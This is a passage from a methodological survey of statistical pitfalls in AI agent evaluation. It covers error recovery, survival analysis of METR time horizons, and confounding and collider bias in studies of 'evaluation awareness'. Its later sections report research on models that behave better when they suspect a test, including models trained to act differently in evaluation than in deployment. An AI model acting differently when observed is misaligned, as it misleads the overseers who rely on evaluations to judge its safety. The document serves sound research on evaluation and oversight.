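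A stronger test would resemble the experiment with running totals. The experimenter would save the computer's state at the moment of an error and restart the agent from there many times. In half of the restarts, the agent's history would include an earlier error of the same type and the agent's recovery from it. In the other half, the history would include an equally long stretch of successful work instead. The current error and the task would be the same in both groups, so a difference in recovery rates would show the effect of the earlier experience.

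Duan and colleagues also found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This comparison has a similar flaw. An agent can only recover from some errors and not others if it makes at least two errors, so that group probably includes harder tasks than the other groups.

### Lessons from bad luck

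Agents can also carry the effects of chance from one run to the next by writing notes for themselves. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 fictional workplace tasks, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of past runs, one tool worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The experimenter scripted a previous run, including which tool the agent used and whether it worked. A model read the transcript and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the log, the scripted run's result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

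When the 11 models read a lesson after a scripted failure of the better tool, they chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases on average. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, they did so in only 0.4%. The log was the same in both conditions, and the better tool was still clearly better. The experimenter assigned the failure, so task difficulty cannot explain the difference. When the models read the same lesson after a reported success, they chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases, so both the lesson and the reported failure were needed to change the choice.

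Lucky successes had almost no such effect. After the worse tool happened to work, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

Results also varied widely between models around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after the failure and the lesson, compared with 4.3% with the irrelevant note. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose it after the better tool had been used, with either note.

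Some of the switching may have been reasonable. The effect was about 4 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. It was about 18 points in the other half, where an agent could suspect that the better tool had developed a fault.

Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the rate of choosing the worse tool. Telling the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for both successes and failures, which also allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

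This kind of carry-over would be hard to find in ordinary success rates. If the two tools work 86.5% and 60% of the time, choosing the worse one 11 percentage points more often lowers the next run's chance of success by only 3 points. Detecting that from a sequence of successes and failures would take around 9,000 runs. Nakayashiki could measure it precisely by assigning the outcomes and recording the agent's choice.

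Earlier results can also change which tasks an agent attempts. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Each model could solve about half of them and could see its earlier attempts and results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, and its average profit rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

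Claude's profit rose mainly because it declined more contracts, since it did not get better at telling which ones it could solve. A positive average profit still implies it succeeded on more than half of the contracts it accepted. An evaluator who looked only at accepted contracts might wrongly conclude the model had got better at coding. Barkan and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing all first contracts with all ninth contracts, including those the model declined.

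Evaluators who compare the same step across repeated runs should therefore clear the agent's memory between runs. If the agent can read its notes from earlier runs, the runs aren't independent, and one chance failure can affect many of them.

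## Reading failure rates over the length of a task

An evaluator may also want to know whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, has two relevant measures. The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next step or minute, given no failure so far. The *survival curve* gives the share of runs that have not yet failed at each point. With a constant hazard of 5% per step, about 60% of runs (0.95¹⁰) survive ten steps and about 36% survive twenty.

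A mix of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard fall even if no run becomes safer. The hazard might also fall because the agent becomes more reliable as it works, in which case an operator could safely leave it alone after a good start.

### Why mixed tasks make the hazard fall

Suppose an evaluator starts 500 runs on easy tasks, where the agent has a 2% chance of failing at each step, and 500 on hard tasks, where the chance is 20%. A failure ends the run.

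| Step | Easy runs still going | Hard runs still going | Combined hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11% |
| 5 | 461 | 205 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 417 | 67 | 4.5% |
| 20 | 341 | 7 | 2.4% |

The combined hazard drops from 11% to 4.5% by step 10 because most of the hard runs have already failed. The 4.5% is a correct forecast for a run picked at random from the survivors. But a hard run that reaches step 10 still has a 20% chance of failing there.

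Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected many examples of this effect. Convicts released from prison are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. The same pattern would appear if each person's risk stayed constant but was higher in one group than in another. In their illustration, 80% of the population has a hazard of .06 and the rest .01. The combined hazard starts at .05 and falls to about .014 by time 75.

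The combined hazard can fall while the risk is rising for everyone who can fail. If the risk of divorce rises steadily in 95% of marriages and is zero in the other 5%, the observed divorce rate rises and then falls.

If an evaluator knows the step at which each run failed, the remedy is to run each task many times and calculate its hazard separately.

### Runs that stop at a limit

Many runs end at a step or time limit before the agent fails or finishes. Survival analysis treats such a run as *censored*, meaning the evaluator knows only that the agent had not failed by the limit.

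Suppose the hazard is 5% at every step and the software stops all runs after 20 steps. If the evaluator drops the 36% of runs that reach the limit, all the remaining runs fail by step 20. Their hazard appears to rise from 7.8% at step 1 to 12% at step 10 and 100% at step 20, which looks like a severe error spiral. If the evaluator instead counts the stopped runs as failures at step 20, the hazard shows a false jump at that step.

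The *Kaplan-Meier* method avoids both errors. At each step, it divides the number of failures by the number of runs still going, then multiplies the survival chances of successive steps. A censored run counts in the denominator until it stops. In the example, this gives the correct failure rate of 5% at every step, although the data provide no information about step 21.

The method assumes that censored runs would have failed at the same rate as the runs that continued. A fixed limit on steps satisfies this assumption, but a limit on time or tokens may not, because agents in trouble often use more of both. Suppose 100 runs would reach step 10. Of these, 40 are in trouble and have a 20% chance of failing at that step, while the other 60 are going well and have a 2% chance. The true hazard is 9.2%. If a token limit has already stopped half of the troubled runs, the measured hazard is 6.5%.

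*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies these methods to 84,540 runs of a test modeled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. The paper counts taking the small reward as a failure and treats runs that reached the end as censored.

Agents took the reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at some point in 17.6%, so the average hazard over the other 19 steps was only about 0.7% per step. Some of this drop probably comes from pooling eight models and 64 experimental conditions, since some models were especially likely to give in early. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each step and adjustments for the model and conditions. This can remove the effect of differences the researchers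 recorded, but not of unrecorded ones.

### The dispute over a half-life

METR's time-horizon data contain no failure times, only each task's human length and the outcome of each run. METR fits a curve to these results, which gives the chance of success on a task of human length *t* as

*S*(*t*) = 1/[1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. Because the curve falls with length, it looks like a survival curve, and several researchers have read it as one.

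In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested the simplest model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This would make sense if a task were a long series of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the task.

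If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be .32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of .25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Human success rates fell much more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard would give a 0.4% success rate at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, the correct figure for 6 hours.) The actual rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also noted that pooling people of different ability would slow the decline. In a footnote, he warned that pooling tasks with different hazards could also slow the decline for AI agents.

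Hamilton (2026) then fitted *Weibull* curves to METR's data. These have the form *S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^κ], where *s* sets the time scale and the shape κ determines how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is higher, and falls if κ is lower. For example, if κ is 0.6, the hazard at 60 minutes is about 40% of the hazard at 6 minutes.

Hamilton found Weibull shape parameters between .6 and .9 for leading models and about .37 for humans. He concluded that agents "get better over time" within a task, and that humans improve even more. He cautioned that long tasks in the data are also difficult, and that METR's curve fits about as well as the Weibull.

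This analysis persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard rate, mainly because the fitted shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, 2026). But every model attempted largely the same mix of tasks, so a mixture effect would also lower the fitted shape for all of them. His post does not revisit the warning in his earlier footnote.

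The choice of curve matters most when estimating performance at high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours, a constant hazard implies that it succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the 99% horizon is only 31 seconds. Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and that the data can't distinguish between them.

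### What the curve cannot show

The horizon curve describes how success varies across tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve cannot establish that the hazard decreases as a task proceeds.

The first part of the argument is that constant hazards can produce the curve exactly. Suppose every task has its own constant hazard λ, and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/*h*. The average success rate on tasks of length *t* is then

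∫ *h* e^(−*h*λ) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *h*/(*h* + *t*) = 1/(1 + *t*/*h*).

This is METR's curve with β = 1. Zhao shows that mixtures of constant hazards can also produce any such curve with a smaller β, and any Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 1 or less.

The second part allows the hazard to change within a task. Suppose that a run on task *i* succeeds with probability

*p*ᵢ = exp[−*Z*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ/*s*)^*k*].

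Here *Z*ᵢ is the difficulty of the task, and *k* is the within-task shape, which is the same for all tasks. The hazard rises within a task if *k* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Zhao proves that this model can produce a Weibull curve of shape κ if and only if *k* is at least κ. The same holds for METR's curve, with β in place of κ.

The fitted shape is only a lower bound on the shape within each task, because mixing tasks of different difficulty always lowers the fitted value. Hard tasks fail disproportionately early, so the combined hazard falls faster, or rises more slowly, than the hazard within each task. A fitted shape of .6 therefore shows only that the within-task shape is .6 or more. A within-task shape of .6 would mean a falling hazard, 1 a constant hazard and 3 a rising one, and all three are consistent with the fit.

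Zhao simulated tasks that each had a different constant hazard and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.532, although the true shape within each task was 1.

The same objection applies to the human shape parameter of .37. The human data mix people as well as tasks, so the low value is weak evidence that people recover from errors better than AI agents do.

### Agreement between runs of the same task

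Running each task several times can reveal that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs on one task and 30% on another, for an average of 60%. If both tasks had a 60% success rate, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed (pass^2) would be .6² = .36. Instead, it averages (.81 + .09)/2 = .45 across the two tasks. The difference, .09, is the variance of the two tasks' success rates.

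*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves in general that if runs of any given task are independent, average pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power *k*. For *k* of 2 or more, the two are equal only if all tasks have the same success rate. The paper suggests using the gap between them as a quick warning sign.

An evaluator can calculate the gap by subtracting the square of the average success rate from the unbiased estimate of pass^2. This works best with tasks of similar length, because otherwise the gap includes the ordinary difference between short and long tasks. A gap can also appear if something other than the task itself makes its runs tend to succeed or fail together, such as a faulty server that affects all the runs in one batch.

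Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined METR's data on each model's repeated runs of each task. If a model's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans, and the runs were independent, about 60% of these sets of runs should be all successes or all failures. In fact, 83% were. So tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, or runs of the same task are correlated for some other reason, or both.

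In other data too, repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, examined five datasets in which agents attempted the same tasks repeatedly. Depending on the dataset, only 22% to 41% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure. These shares depend on the number of attempts, but they were 35% and 41% in the two datasets with exactly ten attempts per task. If all tasks had the same success rate, anywhere between 10% and 90%, the expected share in those two datasets would be at least 65%.

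Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also show how this can make a failure detector look useful. They scored predictors by the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, where .5 is guessing. A predictor based only on each task's difficulty scored up to .945 when they pooled all tasks, but exactly .5 among runs of the same task by the same model. Real monitors that used the early part of a run scored only .50 to .55 on the within-task comparison. A developer who used such a monitor to decide which runs to stop would mostly be stopping runs of hard tasks, with little ability to tell which attempts were going badly.

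### From agreement to the hazard

Zhao uses the same agreement to estimate the within-task shape. Two independent runs of a task both succeed with probability *p*ᵢ², which is

exp[−2*Z*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ/*s*)^*k*] = exp[−*Z*ᵢ(2^(1/*k*)*t*ᵢ/*s*)^*k*].

The right-hand side is the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. Averaging over tasks gives

chance that both runs succeed at length *t* = *S*(2^(1/*k*)*t*).

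On a log₂ time axis, where each unit is a doubling, the both-succeed curve is the single-run curve shifted left by 1/*k*. If the hazard is constant, two runs have the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, so the shift is exactly 1. If the hazard rises over the task, the total risk doubles before the length does, so the shift is less than 1. It is more than 1 if the hazard falls.

The next table gives an example in which all three rows have the same single-run curve, with β = .8 and a 50% success rate at length *h*.

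| Within-task shape *k* | Hazard within a task | Both runs succeed at length *h* |
|---|---|---|
| .8 | Falls | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 43% |

Inferring the direction of the hazard doesn't require the Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the average hazard up to each point never increases with length, the shift is at least 1 everywhere. If METR's form of curve is correct, a confidence interval for the shift entirely below 1 is evidence against a constant or falling average hazard. An estimate above 1 would not prove that the hazard always falls, because the shift could be below 1 over part of the range.

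### METR's data reanalyzed

Zhao applied this method to both versions of METR's public data, using each model's tasks with at least two runs. In the main analyses, no model in either version had a 95% interval for 1/*k* entirely above 1, so the repeated runs provide no evidence that the hazard falls within a task.

For the strongest models in the older version, the evidence points the other way. Runs in the same batch might share a fault, so Zhao compared only runs from different batches, which were separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times. All five models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was .30, with an interval of .12 to .54. At .30, the task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is only about a fifth shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Under a constant hazard, it would be half that horizon.

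The newer version gives weaker support. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough data to compare batches, and three of those had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, leaving out those whose times METR had estimated, none of the ten had an interval below 1. The smaller number of tasks may partly explain this, but the median estimate across all eligible models also moved closer to 1, from .66 to .78.

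The results rest on the following assumptions, which the data can't verify.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent, or at least those in different batches are | Positive correlation makes the shift too small, which looks like a rising hazard. In one example, a correlation of .1 turned a true shift of .50 into .37 |
| All tasks have the same hazard shape and differ only by a constant factor | No single *k* describes the tasks |
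| The spread of difficulty is the same at every task length | The two curves need not be shifted copies of each other |
| The single-run curve has the form that METR uses | The estimate is off by an unknown amount |
| The number of runs and the exclusion of crashed runs do not distort the mix of tasks or outcomes | In two examples, a true shift of 1 came out as 1.14 and 1.73 |
| Changes in the sources of tasks with length do not distort the curves | The error can go either way. In two examples, a true shift of .50 came out as .70 and .32 |
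| Human times are accurate, or their errors have no effect on the shift | Ordinary measurement noise makes the shift too large, which hides a rising hazard |
| A long task behaves like a longer stretch of the same process | *k* describes how difficulty grows with human time, not how the hazard changes during a run |

Correlation between runs could overturn the result, but it would have to be strong. A remaining correlation of .57 to .77 would move the estimates to 1 for the five models in the older data, and .26 would be enough for one model in the newer data. Zhao tested whether runs in the same batch agree more than runs in different batches and found no clear sign that they do. However, the test would detect a true extra correlation of .1 only 5% to 13% of the time, and it can't detect a cause that links runs in every batch.

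A check with three runs instead of two gave a significantly different estimate for 5 of 20 AI models in the newer data and 3 of 31 in the older data. The statistical model therefore fits some agents poorly. Zhao also did not correct for the large number of intervals.

The last assumption in the table is the most doubtful. METR's data don't include the same task at two lengths, and an eight-hour task is usually a different kind of problem from a one-hour task, rather than the same work continued for longer. METR also explains that a time horizon measures how much human labor an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work independently, so the time axis isn't the agent's own working time.

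Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that human time is a poor measure of progress through a task. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. If a 30-minute task were fifteen 2-minute stretches with a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 90% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of 30-minute tasks.

Without this assumption, a *k* above 1 has another explanation. If a model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, two runs of the same task would always have the same result and the shift would be zero, whatever happened during a run. Zhao's small shifts could therefore mean that models reliably solve some tasks and fail others of the same length. The high rate of unanimous runs fits this explanation at least as well as a rising hazard. Zhao accepts that METR's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

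Zhao's negative result is much stronger because it is a mathematical fact about the curve. Hamilton's fits and Ord's later conclusion don't establish that agents become safer as a task goes on. The evidence that agents become less safe is suggestive for a few models, which are no longer the newest.

### The same task at several lengths

An evaluator could settle the question by varying the length of a task while keeping the kind of work the same. Suppose a job consists of eight similar parts, such as converting eight files, and the agent completes a one-part version in 90% of runs. The evaluator then runs versions with two, four and eight parts many times each. The table shows the expected success rates.

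| Within-task shape | 1 part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 8 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .6 (falling hazard) | 90% | 85% | 79% | 69% |
| 1 (constant) | 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 2 (rising) | 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |

With 100 runs of each version, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, so the eight-part version alone would distinguish these three cases. Comparing the versions separately for each job, then combining the results over many jobs, would prevent a mix of easy and hard jobs from creating the pattern. Varying the order of the parts would prevent a hard final part from looking like a rising hazard.

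If the hazard does change, the evaluator still needs to find out why. Zhao proposes inserting errors into some runs, which would help separate the effect of an agent's earlier mistakes from its ability to recover and from differences between tasks.

The running-total experiment on self-conditioning already uses much of this design. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which means the hazard rose. However, adding numbers is much simpler than software work, so the hazard may follow a different pattern in longer software tasks.

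## Comparing transcripts by what the model wrote or did

Evaluators often group finished runs by whether something happened during them, such as the agent remarking that it was being tested, reasoning at length or using a particular tool. They then compare how often the agent misbehaved or succeeded in each group. These comparisons can be confounded because the evaluator did not assign which runs had the event.

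The most studied event of this kind is *verbalized evaluation awareness*, in which a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. If models behave better when they suspect a test, evaluations make them look safer than they will be in use. An evaluator might therefore compare transcripts with and without the remark, or drop those that contain it, but either approach can produce a false finding.

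### A remark that makes no difference

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 500 times on blatant prompts, which are obviously artificial, and 500 times on subtle ones. On blatant prompts, the agent mentions a test in 60% of runs and misbehaves in 5%. On subtle prompts, it mentions a test in 10% of runs and misbehaves in 30%. Within each kind of prompt, the agent misbehaves equally often whether or not it mentions a test.

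| | Runs that mention a test | Runs that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant prompts | 15 of 300 misbehave (5%) | 10 of 200 misbehave (5%) |
| Subtle prompts | 15 of 50 misbehave (30%) | 135 of 450 misbehave (30%) |
| Pooled | 30 of 350 misbehave (8.6%) | 145 of 650 misbehave (22.3%) |

The pooled misbehavior rates differ only because 86% of the runs with the remark used blatant prompts, compared with 31% of the runs without it. The difference has a p-value below one in a million, and someone who saw only the pooled rates could wrongly conclude that suspecting a test cuts misbehavior by more than half.

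This confounding by prompt also affects real data. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* points out that the prompts that lead a model to mention a test are often ones it would tend to refuse anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. In the pooled runs, it refused 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety limits, and 34.7% when it did not mention a test. Weighting each prompt equally gives 73.6% and 38.8%, which shrinks the gap from 45 points to 35. Some confounding may remain, because six of the prompts produced no runs with that remark.

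The remedy is to compare runs with and without the remark on exactly the same prompt, then average the differences over prompts. This takes many runs when the remark is rare. If each run has a 5% chance of containing it and each prompt is run eight times, only about a third of prompts will have at least one run with the remark.

### Dropping the runs that mention a test

An evaluator who drops the "aware" transcripts wants to see how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. In the example, this leaves 650 runs with a misbehavior rate of 22.3%, but the true rate over all 1,000 runs is 17.5%. The error is the same as before. Dropping the transcripts removes 300 blatant runs but only 50 subtle ones, so subtle prompts now make up 69% of the data instead of half.

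The filter can also make two models that misbehave equally often look different. Suppose a newer model misbehaves as often as the first on each kind of prompt, but mentions a test in 90% of blatant runs. Only 50 blatant runs remain after filtering, and the misbehavior rate among the remaining runs rises to 27.5%. The newer model appears worse because it mentions tests more often.

An evaluator who still wants a rate for runs without the remark should calculate it separately for each prompt and average the results using the original weights. In the example, this gives 17.5% again. Choosing one transcript without the remark as an illustration, as Lynch and colleagues did for their sabotage case, does no harm if the published rate includes every run.

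### When the answer comes first

Comparing runs of the same prompt doesn't help if the model settles on its answer before it makes the remark. Suppose a model decides to refuse a request in half of its runs. In 20% of the runs where it has decided to refuse, and in 5% of the others, it then adds that the request may be a test. The refusal rate is 80% among runs with the remark and 46% among runs without it, even though the remark came too late to affect the decision.

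Even if the remark appears before the answer in the transcript, that doesn't rule this out. A model can be very likely to refuse before it has written anything, and the remark may then be part of its justification.

### Collider bias

*Collider bias* arises when two things each make a third more likely, and the evaluator looks only at cases where the third occurred. The first two can then appear related even if they are independent.

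Suppose an evaluator adds an unrealistic detail to a random half of 1,000 runs, and the agent misbehaves in 20% of runs whether or not they include the detail. The agent writes long reasoning in 60% of runs with the detail, misbehavior or both, and in 10% of runs with neither.

| | All runs | Runs with long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| With the detail | 100 of 500 misbehave (20%) | 60 of 300 misbehave (20%) |
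| Without the detail | 100 of 500 misbehave (20%) | 60 of 100 misbehave (60%) |

An evaluator who reads only the long transcripts, perhaps because they reveal more, would conclude that the detail cuts misbehavior from 60% to 20%. In runs without the detail, misbehavior was the main reason for long reasoning, so those long transcripts greatly overrepresent it. Randomly assigning the detail doesn't prevent this bias, because the evaluator selects transcripts after the runs. Reading only the runs that mention a test can cause the same problem.

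Zhuang and Aranguri acknowledge a problem of this kind in part of their study. They *steered* the model toward treating a prompt as a test by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations while it was writing. Among the runs with a remark about testing, the share that mentioned only safety limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. But steering also changes which runs contain such a remark. Zhuang and Aranguri explain that it may have altered what the model wrote in the same sort of runs, or changed which runs entered the comparison.

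### Runs that end too soon

A run has to last long enough for an event to happen in it. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 10% chance of failing the task at each one, and a random half of the runs that reach step 6 use a checking tool there that has no effect. Of 1,000 runs, about 590 reach step 6 and 295 use the tool, and 59% of those 295 succeed. Only 25% of the other 705 runs succeed, because most of them failed before step 6.

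Medical researchers call this error *immortal time bias*. The remedy is to compare only the runs that reached step 6, grouped by what the agent did at that step. Both groups then succeed 59% of the time.

The length of a model's reasoning can similarly affect how often it mentions being tested. If the model has a 1% chance of mentioning it in each 100 words, the remark appears in 18% of transcripts with 2,000 words of reasoning but only 2% of those with 200. A model that refuses briefly and complies after long deliberation would then mention tests mostly when it complies.

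### Adding and removing the remark in eight models

To find out whether the remark itself changes behavior, researchers have to control where it appears. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) did this with eight open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120b, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-397B. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each. In one, answers were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 4. Another offered choices in which misaligned behavior would serve the model's goal. The other two covered moral dilemmas and political opinions.

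Their study has three parts:

- **Natural comparison.** They ran each model ten times per prompt, split the runs by whether the reasoning mentioned a test, and took the most common answer in each group.
- **Insertion.** They took reasoning without the remark, inserted a sentence about being evaluated either at the start or about a third of the way through, and let the model continue. For the control, they inserted a sentence at the same place about the model's own thinking that had nothing to do with evaluation.
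- **Removal.** They cut the reasoning just before the first remark and let the model continue, repeating this until it finished without mentioning a test. For the control, they cut the reasoning just after the remark.

They measured changes in the distribution of answers with Cohen's ω, for which .1 is conventionally a small effect, .3 a medium one and .5 a large one. When they pooled the models, inserting the remark a third of the way through had almost no effect on any benchmark (ω of .06 or less), and removing it had at most a small one (.12). In the natural comparison, no answer's frequency changed by more than 3.7 percentage points. One ω there reached .31, which is possible with such a small shift if the answer was rare to begin with. The choices between aligned and misaligned behavior hardly changed in any part of the study.

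Inserting the remark at the start had larger effects. On political questions, it made noncommittal answers 11.3 points more common (ω = .27), whereas inserting it a third of the way through had an ω of only .01. Knecht and colleagues infer that models commit to an answer early and that later remarks reflect it. This is plausible, but the result also shows that an early remark can influence an answer. The effect of natural remarks may therefore depend on how early models tend to make them.

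The pooled results hide some differences between models. Most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B. With the insertion, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points toward left-leaning political answers, while other models that changed became more noncommittal, so these shifts partly canceled out.

The first and third parts of the design also have weaknesses. Taking the most common answer can hide a real effect, because a remark that raised the rate of some behavior from 10% to 40% would usually leave the most common answer unchanged. It can also create a false effect when the groups differ in size. If a behavior occurs in 30% of runs regardless of any remark, it is the majority answer in 30% of groups with one run but in only 10% of groups with nine.

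The removal experiment keeps only runs in which the model doesn't make the remark again after the cut. Suppose the remark has no effect on refusals and half of all continuations end in refusal, but the model repeats the remark in 80% of those and in 50% of the others. Among the continuations without the remark, only 29% are refusals, compared with 50% in the control, so removing the remark would appear to reduce refusals by 21 points. Knecht and colleagues also often reached their limit of 20 attempts without getting a continuation that omitted the remark. If the model repeats the remark 90% of the time, all 20 attempts will fail on about 12% of prompts, so the prompts on which the model repeats it most often are probably underrepresented.

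The insertion experiment has neither problem and is the study's best evidence that a generic remark partway through the reasoning makes little difference to these models on these benchmarks.

### Why Kimi K2.5 gave a different answer

Aranguri and Bloom (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, they found that models mentioned a test in roughly 3–6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often in those runs. They also tested for a causal effect in Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, a set of adversarially worded harmful requests. By Zhuang and Aranguri's account, the study sampled continuations from just before and just after the sentence about testing, and found that the sentence itself caused the change in compliance.

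Even if the remark caused the whole difference, its effect on a benchmark's overall score would be small. At the upper end of both ranges, the model would refuse 18 percentage points more often in 6% of runs, which would raise the overall refusal rate by about 1 point. The effect would be larger for a model that mentions tests more often, or one that also acts on suspicions it doesn't write down.

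*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues (2025) in which adding or removing reasoning about evaluation also changed how often models took covert actions.

The choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement, because Knecht and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5 and found almost no effect on safety when they inserted the remark partway through. The choice of benchmark is a more likely explanation. Their models rarely gave unsafe answers, so the remark couldn't make them much safer. If a model already refuses 97% of requests, its refusal rate can rise by at most 3 points. On the FORTRESS prompts that Zhuang and Aranguri selected, Qwen3-32B refused only 44.7% of the time, so its behavior could shift a lot in either direction.

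The content of the remark may also matter. Knecht and colleagues inserted a few general sentences, whereas a model's own remark usually responds to the prompt. Zhuang and Aranguri distinguish remarks that the user is testing the model's abilities from remarks that the user is testing its limits. In unaltered runs of the same prompts, Qwen3-32B complied 57.3% of the time after remarks about testing its abilities and 25.2% after remarks about testing its limits.

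To test whether this difference was causal, they took a run without any such remark for each of 52 prompts, replaced one sentence of the reasoning and sampled 50 continuations. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between a sentence about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect: its discussion says that remarks about abilities lead to fewer refusals, but one passage of the results says that they reduce compliance, which may be a mix-up between the two measures. If different kinds of remarks have opposite effects, their average effect could be close to zero.

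Running both designs with Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS, using the same sentences and scoring, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the benchmark and how much from the method.

### Recognition without the remark

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In the opening example, the agent might have recognized every blatant prompt as a test but said so only 60% of the time. That recognition could be the whole reason it misbehaved in 5% of blatant runs instead of 30%. Comparing the blatant runs where it mentioned the test with those where it didn't would still show no difference in misbehavior, because the agent recognized the test in both groups.

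How often a model spontaneously mentions that it may be in an evaluation is a poor guide to how often it recognizes one. Donnelly and colleagues report AISI figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified more evaluations than Opus 4.5 when asked after the interaction (45.5% versus 12.5%), but raised the possibility unprompted in fewer runs (2.3% versus 11.0%). Asking afterwards, however, may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have during the task.

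Researchers have also looked for recognition in models' internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used simple classifiers called probes to separate evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations. The probes did better than chance in all six models, but their scores correlated only weakly (below .19) with whether a prompt led the model to mention a test. Part of the reason may be that at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of such a remark. Probes can also detect features of a prompt that the model doesn't treat as signs of a test.

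*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that a model can still behave differently in evaluations after remarks about evaluation are removed from its reasoning. The paper studied models that researchers had trained to use Python type hints, which are optional notes about data types, more often in evaluations than in deployment. Resampling the reasoning removed every detected remark about evaluation, but the gap in the use of type hints remained, at 7.0% in one model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the models were trained to have this gap, the result shows that it can persist without such remarks, but not that this is common.

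An experiment on an ordinary model suggests the same thing. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most when a model was writing about being tested. Holding those neurons at their usual level for other text nearly eliminated remarks about being tested. In QwQ-32B, it also reduced refusals, even in runs that had no such remarks to begin with. The loss of the remarks explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

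Unspoken recognition doesn't necessarily explain the rest, because Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons also contribute directly to refusal. When the team preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals came back while the remarks stayed rare. An intervention meant to make a model less aware of tests can therefore reduce refusals directly, which is a serious problem for experiments that use steering to measure the effect of awareness.

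### Unusual tool calls and failed runs

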